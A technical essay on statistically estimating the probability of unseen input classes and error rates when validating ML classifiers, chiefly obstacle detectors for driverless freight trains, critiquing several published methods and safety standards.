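The limit of 0.006% is valid only if the draws could have fallen outside the catalogue. If the tester builds the catalogue from 50,000 draws and then checks the same draws against it, none can belong to a new class. Finding no new class is then no evidence that the missing mass is small, and the plug-in estimate is always zero for the same reason. In the example, the claimed limit would be a hundredth of the true missing mass.

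The opposite mistake is to overestimate the probability of classes missing from a catalogue. This can happen when a tester has a catalogue from earlier work but calculates the Good–Turing estimate from the fresh sample alone, because some of the singletons will belong to classes already in the catalogue. The tester should count only the singletons from outside it. The same applies to a list that experts wrote before sampling. If they had listed 100 of the 303 singleton classes in advance, the estimate for the list and the sample together would be 203/50,000, or about 0.41%.

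When the fresh sample is complete, the tester can combine it with the first one. In the example, the combined sample of 100,000 draws would have about 368 singletons, which gives an estimate of 0.37% for the enlarged catalogue. The limit of 0.67% also holds for that catalogue, because adding classes can only reduce the missing mass. But the combined sample cannot serve as a new zero-discovery test, since the enlarged catalogue already includes every class in that sample.

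### Repeated attempts

A tester who finds a new class will normally add it to the catalogue and restart the count with new draws. Restarting is necessary but not always enough. If the missing mass consists of many tiny classes, adding one barely reduces it, so an inadequate catalogue has up to a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. The chance of passing within ten attempts could be as high as 40%, and with unlimited attempts the catalogue would almost certainly pass eventually. The earlier example of two missing classes did not have this problem because finding the first one halved the missing mass.

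The tester can divide the 5% among the attempts in advance, for example by allowing a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt and halving it for each later attempt. The total stays below 5% however many attempts there are. For a limit of 0.006%, the first attempt needs about 61,500 draws without a new class, compared with about 50,000 for a single test. Each later attempt needs about 11,600 more than the one before.

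Fixing the total number of draws and allowing for one or two discoveries may be simpler. The tester leaves the catalogue unchanged until the end and counts every draw that falls outside it, including repeats of the same new class. One such draw in 50,000 gives a 95% limit of 0.0095%. To keep the limit within 0.006%, the tester must make about 79,000 draws if the plan allows one discovery and about 105,000 if it allows two. The tester can then add the new classes without starting again. This plan is usually better for a large catalogue, where a run with no discoveries is unlikely.

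### Heavy tails

The rare classes determine how quickly more data reduces the missing mass. In the example they are all equally likely, so each additional 100,000 draws divides the missing mass by about 2.7. Real collections often have a heavy tail, in which ever rarer classes still hold a noticeable share of the total probability.

Suppose the class in position j has probability proportional to 1/j². After n draws, the sample probably includes the classes with probability above roughly 1/n, which are those in positions up to about $\sqrt{n}$. The sum of 1/j² beyond position J is about 1/J, so the missing mass shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A more careful calculation gives $0.69/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as much data reduces the missing mass only tenfold.

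| Draws | Missing mass, 1,000 equal rare classes | Missing mass, probabilities falling as 1/j² |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 0.88% | 0.62% |
| 50,000 | 0.61% | 0.31% |
| 200,000 | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| 500,000 | 0.007% | 0.10% |
| 5,000,000 | practically zero | 0.03% |

To bring the missing mass down to 0.006%, a tester would need about 510,000 draws in the first case and 130 million in the second. Early results can be misleading about which case applies, because the missing mass falls faster over the first 50,000 draws in the heavy-tailed collection. A developer who extrapolates from those draws could therefore badly misjudge how many more are needed.

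Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply this to road testing. They imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving, which feed a much larger simulation campaign, and 10 million miles of road tests. Many kinds of event that each happen once in 100 million miles on average will be missing from the recordings, but together the missing kinds will occur much more often. For example, if there are 1,000 such kinds, about 368 will be missing, and a car will meet one of those about every 270,000 miles. These events could invalidate a claim that fatal accidents will be at least 100 million miles apart on average, even if the road tests passed without incident.

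Koopman and Wagner conclude that when hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones before release may cost too much. They propose that developers release a car when the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, then use data from operation, including near misses, to reduce the uncertainty. They also require rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture, and warn against lowering the initial standard because later updates will supposedly fix any problems. Their argument about the limits of testing is convincing. But the first passengers and other road users would bear the remaining risk, so a developer who follows this plan should at least estimate the missing mass before release.

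### Blind-spot mass

A classifier may not have learned much about a class with only one or two examples in the data, but the missing mass excludes such classes because they have been seen. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the missing mass to include them. They define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all classes with fewer examples than a chosen support threshold. When the threshold is one, this is the ordinary missing mass.

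They applied it to programs that recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from motion sensors. One dataset, collected with an industry partner, has 1,674 short windows of sensor data from 12 activities. The other has 1,533 windows from 14 activities, recorded from two people in the public PAMAP2 dataset. They also used 275 hospital admissions from a public database, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. At a support threshold of five, the blind-spot mass was about 95% for both the hospital admissions and a finely divided version of the industry dataset.

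Pal and colleagues take the agreement between two such different fields as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems. The evidence is weak because the result depends on how finely they divide the data. In PAMAP2 they first treated each activity as a class. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of classes from 14 to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. Even with 78 classes, those with fewer than five windows can contain at most 312 of the 1,533 windows, or 20%. To reach 95% in the industry dataset, they must have divided its 1,674 windows into at least 398 classes. If every window had its own class, the figure would be 100%.

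The calculation also differs from the Good–Turing method in the paper's title. Pal and colleagues describe the Good–Turing estimate for a threshold of one, but they computed all their results with plug-in frequencies. These give unseen classes a probability of zero, so at a threshold of one the result would be zero for any dataset.

The leave-one-out argument shows that the mistake is much smaller at a threshold of five. If a class occurs five times and the tester leaves out one of its draws, four remain, which is below the threshold. The Good–Turing version is therefore the share of draws whose class occurs at most five times, while the plug-in version counts only classes that occur at most four times. For the hospital data, the published figure means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times. The other 14 can include at most one code that occurred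 exactly five times, so the corrected result would be between 94.9% and 96.7%.

The overlap between windows in PAMAP2 is harder to correct. Each window lasts five seconds and a new one starts every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data and often belong to the same class. A single brief movement can count as two examples, which makes the estimated blind-spot mass too small.

All these windows also come from only two people, so they give very little information about how a third person would move. A better check would leave out one person at a time and calculate the share of that person's windows whose class never occurs in the other's data. The average of the two shares would be a very rough estimate of how much of a new person's movement is missing from one person's data. A useful estimate would need many more people.

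## Applying the test to a trained neural network

In the catalogues so far, people or clustering programs grouped the inputs. A trained network may group the same inputs quite differently, so Gleirscher and colleagues take the input classes for their obstacle detector for freight trains from the network itself. They want to estimate how likely the network is to label a real obstacle "no obstacle". They propose a coupon-collector test because they think counting such errors directly would take too many images, but the test needs about as many.

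### Classes taken from the network

A digital image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Gradually changing these numbers can turn one image into another, and the images in between form a path. Most of them would look meaningless to a person, but the network produces an output for each one.

Alessandro Benfenati and Alessio Marta worked out how to find paths along which this output never changes. They treat each layer of the network as a smooth mapping from one space to the next, and measure the length of a path by how much the output changes along it. A path of length zero is called a null curve. Gleirscher and colleagues scale the output so that 1 means "obstacle" and anything lower means "no obstacle". Two images with the output 1 belong to the same class if a null curve joins them, and to different classes if every path between them passes through images labelled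 "no obstacle".

For example, suppose a toy network takes a single number x between 0 and 10 and outputs 1 for x from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 8, and a lower value everywhere else. Images of cars lie in the first interval and nearly all images of cows in the second. The inputs 1.5 and 2.5 are in the same class because the output stays at 1 between them. The inputs 2 and 7 are in different classes because the only path between them passes through values such as 4.5, which the network labels "no obstacle". The network therefore has two obstacle classes. Images of fallen trees lie between 9 and 9.5, outside both classes, so the network misses them.

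A follow-up report by two of the same researchers and two colleagues, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), simplifies the construction. It uses a function that is zero for every image with a given label. Any path that stays among those images is then a null curve, so a class is a connected region of images with the same label.

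### The verification runs

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the tester can draw images randomly and independently from a large database of images showing obstacles on railway tracks. In each verification run, the tester draws images until every known class has come up at least once. If a "substantial number" of images fit no class, the developers retrain the network with more images, determine its new classes and start again. The tester uses the successful runs to estimate each class's probability. The tester also uses the lengths of these runs to find how many draws cover all the classes with probability τ, as in the simulation by Hauer and colleagues.

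The tester then supposes that the runs have missed a set u of obstacle images that the network labels "no obstacle". This set is the hypothetical missing class, and its probability $p_u$ replaces $p_{new}$. The tester calculates how many runs are needed to reach every class, including u, with probability τ. If those runs produce no image from u, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the network's classes are complete.

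In the toy example, suppose 60% of the obstacles the network recognises are cars and 40% are cows. A run then takes 3.2 images on average. For $p_u$ = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the tester needs 2,994 images, or about 945 runs.

### Why this is a zero-failure test

Every image in the database shows a real obstacle, and the network's classes together contain every image that it labels "obstacle". An image outside all of these classes is therefore a false negative. The tester can find such images by comparing the network's labels with the correct ones, without working out any classes.

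Drawing n images and finding none outside the classes is thus a zero-failure test, which uses independent inputs and passes only if no failure occurs. A pass gives an upper bound on the share of obstacles that the network misses. The bound uses the previous section's formula for a fixed catalogue and a fresh sample, with the error rate in place of the missing mass.

The direct error estimate is the number of missed obstacles divided by the number of images. Gleirscher and colleagues call it unsuitable because small error probabilities require very large samples. They cite a calculation that estimating a probability of about $10^{-12}$ would take about $10^{13}$ images. But their own test with $p_u = 10^{-12}$ takes about $3 \times 10^{12}$ images at 95% confidence and $7 \times 10^{12}$ at 99.9%. These samples are also too large to be feasible, so dividing the inputs into classes does not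 solve the problem.

The networks they consider would also fail the test. From published results, they conclude that the error probability of a detection channel will be at least 2% with 2023 technology. At a rate of 2%, the first false negative occurs after 50 images on average, and the chance of having none in 2,994 images is about 1 in $10^{26}$.

The procedure has no rule for separating scattered errors from members of u, and the network's classes cannot supply one. It needs such a rule if, as one could argue in its defence, u stands for a whole missing kind of obstacle and a few scattered errors should not count. The phrase "substantial number" suggests that the early runs may contain some of these errors. Suppose an unusual view of a cow gives x = 8.1, just outside the cow interval, and a fallen tree gives x = 9.2. The network labels both "no obstacle", along with everything between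 them, so a null curve joins the missed cow to the missed tree. The developers may need more pictures of cows to fix the first error and their first pictures of trees to fix the second.

When people define the classes, a tester can distinguish the network's errors from gaps in the catalogue. The tester draws 3,000 fresh obstacles, checks the network's labels, and has assessors compare each obstacle with the catalogue. Suppose every obstacle belongs to a catalogued kind, but the network mislabels 60, an error rate of about 2%. The 95% upper limits are then about 2.5% for the error rate and 0.1% for the total probability of kinds missing from the catalogue. The catalogue passes even though the network makes errors. If an uncatalogued kind such as a fallen tree turned up, the assessors would notice it even if the network had labelled it correctly.

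### Classes that no real image reaches

Training adjusts a network's output on the training images and may leave odd outputs for images that no camera would produce. Suppose the toy network also outputs "obstacle" for inputs between 4.4 and 4.6, where no real image lies. This interval is a third class under Gleirscher and colleagues' definition. A run ends only when every class has come up, so a run on this network would never end.

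A class that appears once in a million draws of real obstacles is almost as troublesome. Each run would need at least a million images on average, most of them drawn while waiting for a class that the network already labels correctly.

### Drawing again from the same database

The railway procedure draws images from a database of fixed size. Suppose the database holds 10,000 images, each from a separate encounter with an obstacle, and the tester sets $p_u$ = 0.00001. At 95% confidence, the tester needs 299,572 draws, so each image comes up about 30 times on average. A trained network normally labels an image the same way every time, so the repeats add no information about what it misses.

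If a missing kind of obstacle has a probability of 0.00001, a database of 10,000 random encounters has only a 9.5% chance of including it. If the database does not include it, no number of runs will find it. The test therefore has a 9.5% chance of detecting the missing kind, not the calculated 95%. If the network labels all 10,000 images correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 0.03%, and drawing the same images again cannot lower it. The tester should run each image through the network once and count it once.

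### Finding the classes of a real network

Peleska and colleagues tried the class construction on a small network trained on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. They treated the digits 0, 1 and 2 as three types of obstacle and the digits 3 to 9 as "no obstacle". The network has a single 3 × 3 image filter and a hidden layer of 128 units, and classified 98.99% of the held-out images correctly.

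Their program goes through the 60,000 training images one at a time, rather than searching the space of all possible images. For each new image, it looks for a straight line to an earlier image along which the label never changes. If it finds one, the new image joins the earlier image's class, and otherwise it starts a new class. Two parts of one class can end up separate if the image that connects them comes later, but this rarely happened. Every class contains at least one training image, so if the training images are realistic, a class made up entirely of meaningless images can no longer delay a run.

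The program found five classes: two for the digit 1, and one each for 0, 2 and the "no obstacle" digits. All 5,923 training images of a zero were in the same class, despite differences in handwriting. An image with many pixels can change in many ways, so a path can often go around a region that would block it in the one-dimensional toy example. A few dozen random images would cover all five classes, unless one of the two classes for the digit 1 is very small.

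The longest part of the calculation, for the 41,377 "no obstacle" images, took about 3.4 hours on one processor core. Peleska and colleagues expected computing times to remain acceptable for colour images of real obstacles but had not tried any.

The follow-up also divides the images by whether the network's label is correct. Missed obstacles form their own classes, and the network must be wrong about every member of such a class. According to the report, the program has to check that the network stays right or stays wrong along the whole line between two images, but people have labelled only the images at the two ends. In the toy example, the network wrongly outputs "no obstacle" for the cow at 8.1 and the tree at 9.2, but the input 8.5 might show a clear track, for which "no obstacle" is correct. The program can't detect this from the network's output. The point halfway along a straight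 line between two photographs is a blend of both, which may have no correct label. The MNIST results in fact list six missed obstacles from the training data separately from the five classes.

### Whether covering the classes tests the whole network

Peleska and colleagues agree that the direct error estimate is easy to apply. They still prefer to test by class because a tester who ignores the inside of the network cannot show that the test images have used all its relevant neurons and connections. They add that a network can reach its result very differently from a person, so obstacles that look different to us are not necessarily independent samples.

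The second argument confuses how the tester selects the images with what the network does with them. Only the selection determines whether the draws are independent. If the tester draws the images independently from the operating distribution, the limit on the error rate holds for any classifier, including one that nobody can inspect.

Coverage is more useful when the tester doubts that the sample is representative. If 3,000 supposedly random images include none from a class that made up 1% of the training images, the training data or the test sample must differ from normal operation, and the tester should find out which.

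Hitting every class is still weak evidence that the images have exercised the whole network. Five well-chosen images would cover all five classes of the MNIST network, although its hidden layer alone has 128 units. Two images in the same class can activate different units, because the class depends only on the final label. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether the network reached a correct label in the wrong way. Peleska and colleagues count such cases as errors, following a US safety standard for autonomous products. In their example, a network recognises a hat only because there is a face under it, so it might miss a hat lying on a table.

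Classes can be based more closely on how a program works internally. The train's detector has a second channel that uses conventional image processing. For that channel, Gleirscher and colleagues put two images in the same class if they take the same path through the program's code. Covering those classes shows that each known path has run. For the neural network, they recommend a separate search, before the main test, for pairs of similar images where the network labels only one correctly. The search method they suggest measures coverage of the network's internal structure, so it suits this purpose better than classes based on the final label.

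### An error rate with an upper limit

The follow-up no longer requires a test without failures. Peleska and colleagues estimate the probability of a missed obstacle by adding the probabilities of all known classes of missed obstacles. They then add the probability of classes not yet found, cautiously assuming that the network misses everything in them. This answers the objection about ordinary errors, because a missed cow now raises the estimated error rate instead of counting as proof of a missing class.

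The tester divides the test images into w batches, each large enough to cover every known class, and calculates the share of missed obstacles in each batch. With $\bar{p}$ for the average of these shares and s for their standard deviation, the upper confidence limit is

$$\bar{p} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{w}}$$

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s when there are only a few batches.

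Peleska and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, so there are 330 error classes. Missed obstacles and false alarms each make up 2% of the images, and each error class has a probability of about 0.00012. The coupon collector's formula gives 52,617 as the expected number of images needed to cover every class.

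That expected value is only a first guess at the batch size, and the report describes the coupon collector's solution as less important than in the earlier work. By the product formula, a batch of 52,617 images would lack at least one class about 43% of the time. After a simulation, the researchers chose a batch size of 90,000, which covers every class about 99.4% of the time. Five batches total 450,000 images and give an upper limit of 2.09% at 99.9% confidence.

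The average over equal batches is the total number of missed obstacles divided by the total number of images, which is the same as the direct error estimate. The ordinary formula gives an upper limit of 2.06% for the same 450,000 images. The class analysis determined only the batch size, and using so few batches made the upper limit slightly higher.

Peleska and colleagues calculate that the direct method needs 367,702 images, which they consider roughly comparable to 450,000. But their calculation assumes an error rate of 4% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points. At the 2% error rate in their own example, the same margin requires about 188,000 images. Many developers do not need such a narrow margin. If a network misses 2% of obstacles and the developer only has to show that it misses fewer than 4%, a random sample of 2,000 obstacle images has about a 98% chance of showing this at 99.9%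 confidence.

The 2% in the worked example is a share of all images, and only half of them show an obstacle, so the network misses 4% of obstacles. The upper limit of 2.09% corresponds to about 4.2% of obstacles, slightly above the 4% that the freight-train hazard calculation assumes for each channel.

### The probability of an undiscovered class

To find out how common an undiscovered class could be, Peleska and colleagues simulate the same five batches with one additional class. When its probability is $10^{-4}$, the class appears in every batch. At $10^{-5}$, it is missing from one of the five, and they conclude that an undiscovered class can have a probability of at most $10^{-5}$.

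They should have considered the chance that all five batches miss the class, because it stays undiscovered only then. The zero-failure formula covers this case without a simulation. For 450,000 draws, the upper limit on the class's probability is 0.0000067 at 95% confidence and 0.000015 at 99.9%. Their value of 0.00001 corresponds to about 99% confidence, so it is reasonable even though the argument for it is wrong. Adding it to the estimated error rate would raise that rate only from 2% to 2.001%.

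If a test reveals a new class, Peleska and colleagues want to keep the earlier images, rearrange them into larger batches and add more. This is fine for estimating the error rate, but the count has to restart for the limit on undiscovered classes.

The follow-up keeps training, validation and test images separate, but it does not solve the problem of the finite database. The researchers expect real obstacle images to remain scarce, so developers will have to rely heavily on altered or artificially generated ones. Suppose a developer produces 450,000 images from 4,500 real encounters by varying the light and the position of the obstacle. The 95% limit for a missing kind of obstacle must then be calculated from 4,500 draws, not 450,000, which raises it from 0.0007% to 0.07%.

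### What researchers have tried so far

Gleirscher and colleagues did not train or test a network. Peleska and colleagues found the classes of a real network, but the batches, the upper confidence limit and the search for an undiscovered class appear only in the worked example. Their digit network treats images of a 0, 1 or 2 as obstacles. In the 10,000 test images, it labelled 52 of these obstacles "no obstacle", or about 1.7% of them. They conclude that the network is suitable for the obstacle-detection system of a driverless freight train, although handwritten digits provide no evidence about obstacles on a track.

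The planned next step was to train a network on real and artificial railway images, starting with the OSDaR23 recordings, and apply the full method to the network. No such test seems to have been published.

In later railway research, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested a real network in another way. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, they adapted the widely used object detector YOLOv8 to recognise railway signals and connected it to a simulated train in a shunting yard. At each step, the simulation gave the network a random video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. One version stopped the train if the network failed to detect a signal where a map showed one. Of 500 simulated journeys with this version, 82.8% were free of dangerous situations. The researchers then added a program that checked each detection with conventional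 image processing. It removed all the false detections, but the share of safe journeys fell to 63%, partly because the program also rejected some correctly recognised stop signals.

This experiment measures how the network's errors affect the train, which neither of the other two studies did with a real detector. It does not use input classes or estimate the probability that any were missed. The 500 journeys draw on the same collection of video images, so if the videos contain no snow-covered signal, running more simulations cannot show how the network would respond to one.

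## What a passed test does and does not certify

A developer fixes a list of the kinds of obstacle a detector may meet on the track, then draws 50,000 new obstacles at random and finds none of an unlisted kind. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that unlisted kinds make up at most 0.006% of obstacles. But the test doesn't use the detector's answers, so the result would be the same for a detector that always reports a clear track.

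Even if the data include fallen trees, the network may not have learned to recognise them, or may have learned to but still miss some. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), trained systems tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes on rare ones. If one obstacle in 10,000 is a fallen tree, a network that misses every tree and 1% of everything else has an overall error rate of 1.01%, barely higher than if it missed only 1% of the trees.

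The developer therefore has to test the trees separately, and 50,000 draws will include only about five. If the network gets all five right, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for trees is still 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 trees without an error, or about 590,000 random obstacles. Collecting trees on purpose takes less work, but the limit holds only if the developer picks them at random from the trees that trains meet.

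### Two sources of error

The total error rate E has one part from listed classes and one from unlisted classes. With M for the missing mass,

$$E = (1-M)\,e_{known} + M\,e_{unseen}$$

where $e_{known}$ and $e_{unseen}$ are the error rates within the listed and unlisted classes. If M is at most 0.006% and the network gets 1% of the listed obstacles wrong, E is at most 1.006%, even if the network gets every unlisted obstacle wrong. Finding and learning all the missing classes would lower E by no more than 0.006 percentage points. Halving the error rate on familiar obstacles would lower it by 0.5.

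Errors on familiar obstacles limit safety here more than missing classes do, so the developer should spend the next month's budget on familiar obstacles. Missing classes would matter equally only if the error rate on familiar obstacles fell to about 0.006%, around 170 times lower than it is. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that a single classifier makes the decision. Missing classes can matter more when several detectors check each other, as in the freight train's design.

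### Why inputs in one class need not behave alike

Testers of ordinary software often divide the possible inputs into classes and try one or two from each, assuming that the program treats all inputs in a class alike. If a ticket machine charges half fare to everyone under 14, it should treat a passenger aged 8 like one aged 9, and a tester can check this by reading the code. Wiesbrock and Großmann apply the same assumption, called the uniformity hypothesis, to classifiers.

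A neural network contains no such written rule. As the National Academies explain, its training examples serve as its specification, and nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the network behaving smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets an answer between theirs, but training does not guarantee this. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs among the known weaknesses of learned driving systems.

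A network can also identify a class by something that often appears with it. The National Academies mention a bear-or-dog classifier that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A train's detector might recognise cows by the meadow around them and miss one standing at a platform. Testers can look for these shortcuts by changing the backgrounds of test images and checking whether the network's labels change.

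Small, deliberate changes to an image are even harder for networks to handle. An attacker can search for a change that makes the network switch labels, often one too slight for a person to notice. In 2025 the National Academies reported that networks had not got much above 70% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark. Researchers have also fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects.

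Random sampling offers no protection against deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. For example, a tarpaulin could have a pattern that hides whatever lies under it from the detector. The pattern might never occur in ordinary operation, so 50 million random draws would probably not include it, but anyone who knows the pattern could lay the tarpaulin across the track. Developers need to search for such inputs with attack programs and report the results separately from any limit based on random draws.

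### A sampling certificate for robustness

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to get evidence about what happens around the sampled inputs. The method needs two numbers for each input. The first is the network's score for the label it assigns, usually called its confidence, which is unrelated to τ. The second, measured by a separate program, is the distance to the nearest altered input that gets a different label, where distance means the largest change to any pixel.

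For a score κ and a distance ρ, a counterexample is an input that scores at least κ and whose label changes within a distance of less than ρ. If a large enough random sample contains no counterexample, then

$$P(\text{distance} < \rho \mid \text{score} \ge \kappa) < \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{min}}$$

The tester chooses ε, which limits the probability of drawing a counterexample, and $p_{min}$, the smallest share of inputs that must score at least κ. The guarantee holds for all pairs of κ and ρ at once, up to a maximum κ that depends on the sample, so the tester can choose the pair after seeing the results.

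The mathematics resembles coupon collecting with overlapping coupons. Each pair of κ and ρ defines a set of counterexamples, and the sample must include at least one input from every set whose probability is at least ε. There are infinitely many such sets, but the method uses only two numbers for each input, so the required sample size does not grow with the number of pixels or the size of the network. With ε = 0.0001, $p_{min}$ = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the method needs 989,534 inputs and gives a limit of 1%. A looser version needs 31,635 inputs and gives a limit of 5%.

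Most of that effort is needed to let the tester choose κ and ρ afterwards. A tester who fixes both in advance can run an ordinary zero-failure test. For a limit of 1% at 99% confidence, that test needs 459 inputs with a high enough score and no counterexample among them.

Blohm and colleagues tried the method on 40 networks trained on MNIST digits or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The largest networks had about 9.5 million parameters. Some runs measured distances with an attack program, which can overstate the distance by missing the nearest altered input, and others used a verification program, which can understate the distance but not overstate it. They compared each guarantee with 10,000 unseen test images, and 211 of 230 runs were consistent with it. In the worst run, 1.7% of the images above some score had a shorter distance than certified, against a limit of 1%.

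The samples were not independent draws from real data. The researchers added random noise to held-out training images, of which there were about 12,000 for the digits and 10,000 for the photographs, so the larger sample contained 80 to 100 noisy copies of each. They suspect that this explains some of the violations. A second theorem in the paper covers such a mismatch. If Λ is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, the limit becomes

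$$\frac{\varepsilon+\Lambda}{p_{min}-\Lambda}$$

With the stricter settings, a Λ of only 0.1% raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. At 0.5% the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. Applying the method to railway images will require a sample that very closely matches real operation.

A stable label can also be wrong. A network that labels every image "clear track" is perfectly robust by this measure. A tester who knows the correct labels can account for this by recording a distance of zero whenever the network is wrong, since the theorem allows any way of measuring the distance. But then a single wrong image with a score of 0.99 reduces the certified distance to zero for all scores up to 0.99.

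The limit is also an average over many kinds of input. If fallen trees make up 0.5% of the high-scoring images, all of them could be easy to flip without breaking a 1% limit. Blohm and colleagues plan to refine the guarantee by predicted label, but the freight train's detector gives trees and cows the same label, so the refined guarantee would still average over both. The distances cover small changes to pixels, whereas photographs of one tree from two sides differ in almost every pixel. The certificate adds useful evidence about inputs close to typical ones but leaves most of the variation within a class untested.

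### The railway hazard calculation

Gleirscher and colleagues rely on redundancy to make up for imperfect detectors. Each of their three modules reports an obstacle if either of its two channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. They chose this figure as an example, guided by published reports rather than by their coupon-collector test. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, of obstacles. With two obstacles or degraded images every 24 hours, the hazard rate is

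$$\frac{2}{24}\times 0.0016^3 = 3.4\times10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is almost 300 times lower than the tolerable $10^{-7}$ per hour.

The paper gives the wrong rate for a single module, about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The correct rate is 2/24 × 0.0016, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The researchers may have used one event a day instead of two, which would give 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. They later write that each module's rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is consistent with the corrected figure. The error does not affect the final result, and a single module is far from the target with either figure.

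The independence assumption matters much more than the 4% miss rate. If all six channels failed independently, each could miss 10% of obstacles and the train would still meet the target. But suppose every channel misses 40% of the hardest tenth of obstacles and none of the others. Each channel still misses 4% overall. Even if the channels fail independently on the hard obstacles, all six miss 0.1 × 0.4⁶, or 0.04%, of all obstacles. The hazard rate is then 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100,000 times the published result and about 340 times the tolerable rate. This can happen without any unseen class if obstacles within a listed class differ in difficulty.

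Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether two channels' misses are independent. For each image, a program marks the pixels essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of marks are related. If the marks are unrelated, the researchers conclude that the misses are independent too.

That conclusion does not follow, because one channel might look at edges and the other at colours, and both might still miss a fallen tree. Conversely, two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the cow, so the test could reject a sound design. Counting joint misses is simpler. On 10,000 random obstacles, independent channels that each miss 4% should jointly miss about 16. With the hard obstacles described above, they would jointly miss about 160. Even this count cannot detect a shared failure to recognise trees if the 10,000 obstacles include no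 trees.

For any kind of obstacle that all the channels miss, redundancy gives no protection. Write β for the probability that all six miss an obstacle for such a shared reason. The hazard rate is then approximately

$$\frac{2}{24}\left(0.04^6+\beta\right)$$

The first term in the bracket is only 4 × 10⁻⁹, so β must stay below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, the same threshold as for a missing class. Showing this directly at 95% confidence again takes about 2.5 million independent cases, this time with no miss by the complete system. The catalogue test shows only that the missing mass is at most 0.006%. If all six channels missed everything in the unlisted classes, the hazard rate could be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 50 times the tolerable rate. Missing classes hardly mattered for the single classifier with a 1% error rate, but here they could cause about 15,000 times as many misses as the channels'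 independent errors.

A developer could reduce the number of cases by testing the complete system on unfamiliar obstacles. If unlisted kinds make up at most 0.006% of obstacles, and all six channels together miss at most 2% of those, the product is the required 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating the 2% limit at 95% confidence takes only 149 obstacles of kinds absent from every channel's training data, with no joint misses. The two limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence. The weakness is that these 149 obstacles must be typical of the kinds still missing. The National Academies raise the same objection to tests of novelty detectors and conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. The calculation also leaves no allowance for familiar obstacles that all six channels miss, which need separate evidence.

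Different sensors would help more than another camera. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A fallen tree can reflect a laser pulse even if no camera system has learned what a fallen tree looks like. A developer would still have to measure how often the combination of sensors fails.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only for random hardware faults. They therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. It allows a failure model to include a trained network's remaining errors, but that is not evidence that the errors are independent.

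### What the standards require for unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. As Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They must show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria.

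Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) find in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the SOTIF standard has no metric for how well a set of scenarios covers the real world, and no method for determining the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk and leaves the choice to the developer.

A catalogue test can contribute to such an argument, because the total probability of unlisted classes includes the probability of every hazardous scenario in them, but it does not include unknown hazards within listed classes. For example, if the catalogue lists "car cutting in" but nobody has noticed that the system misses silver cars in low sun, the test will count that unknown hazard as covered.

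ANSI/UL 4600 requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard gives long lists of points to consider. The scope section of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls its requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient", and UL expects designers to add to the lists. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the standard gives no numerical hazard targets, so a developer must justify both the threshold for missing classes and the confidence level.

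In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticize industry standards more broadly for terminology that concentrates on specifically identified hazards and assumes that a person supervises the vehicle. A missing input class is a hazard that nobody has specifically identified, and a driverless train has no driver to notice the tree.

The two standards also differ on deliberate interference. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. UL includes physical attacks and foreseeable abuse but leaves out most details of information security. Probably only the UL standard would cover the patterned tarpaulin.

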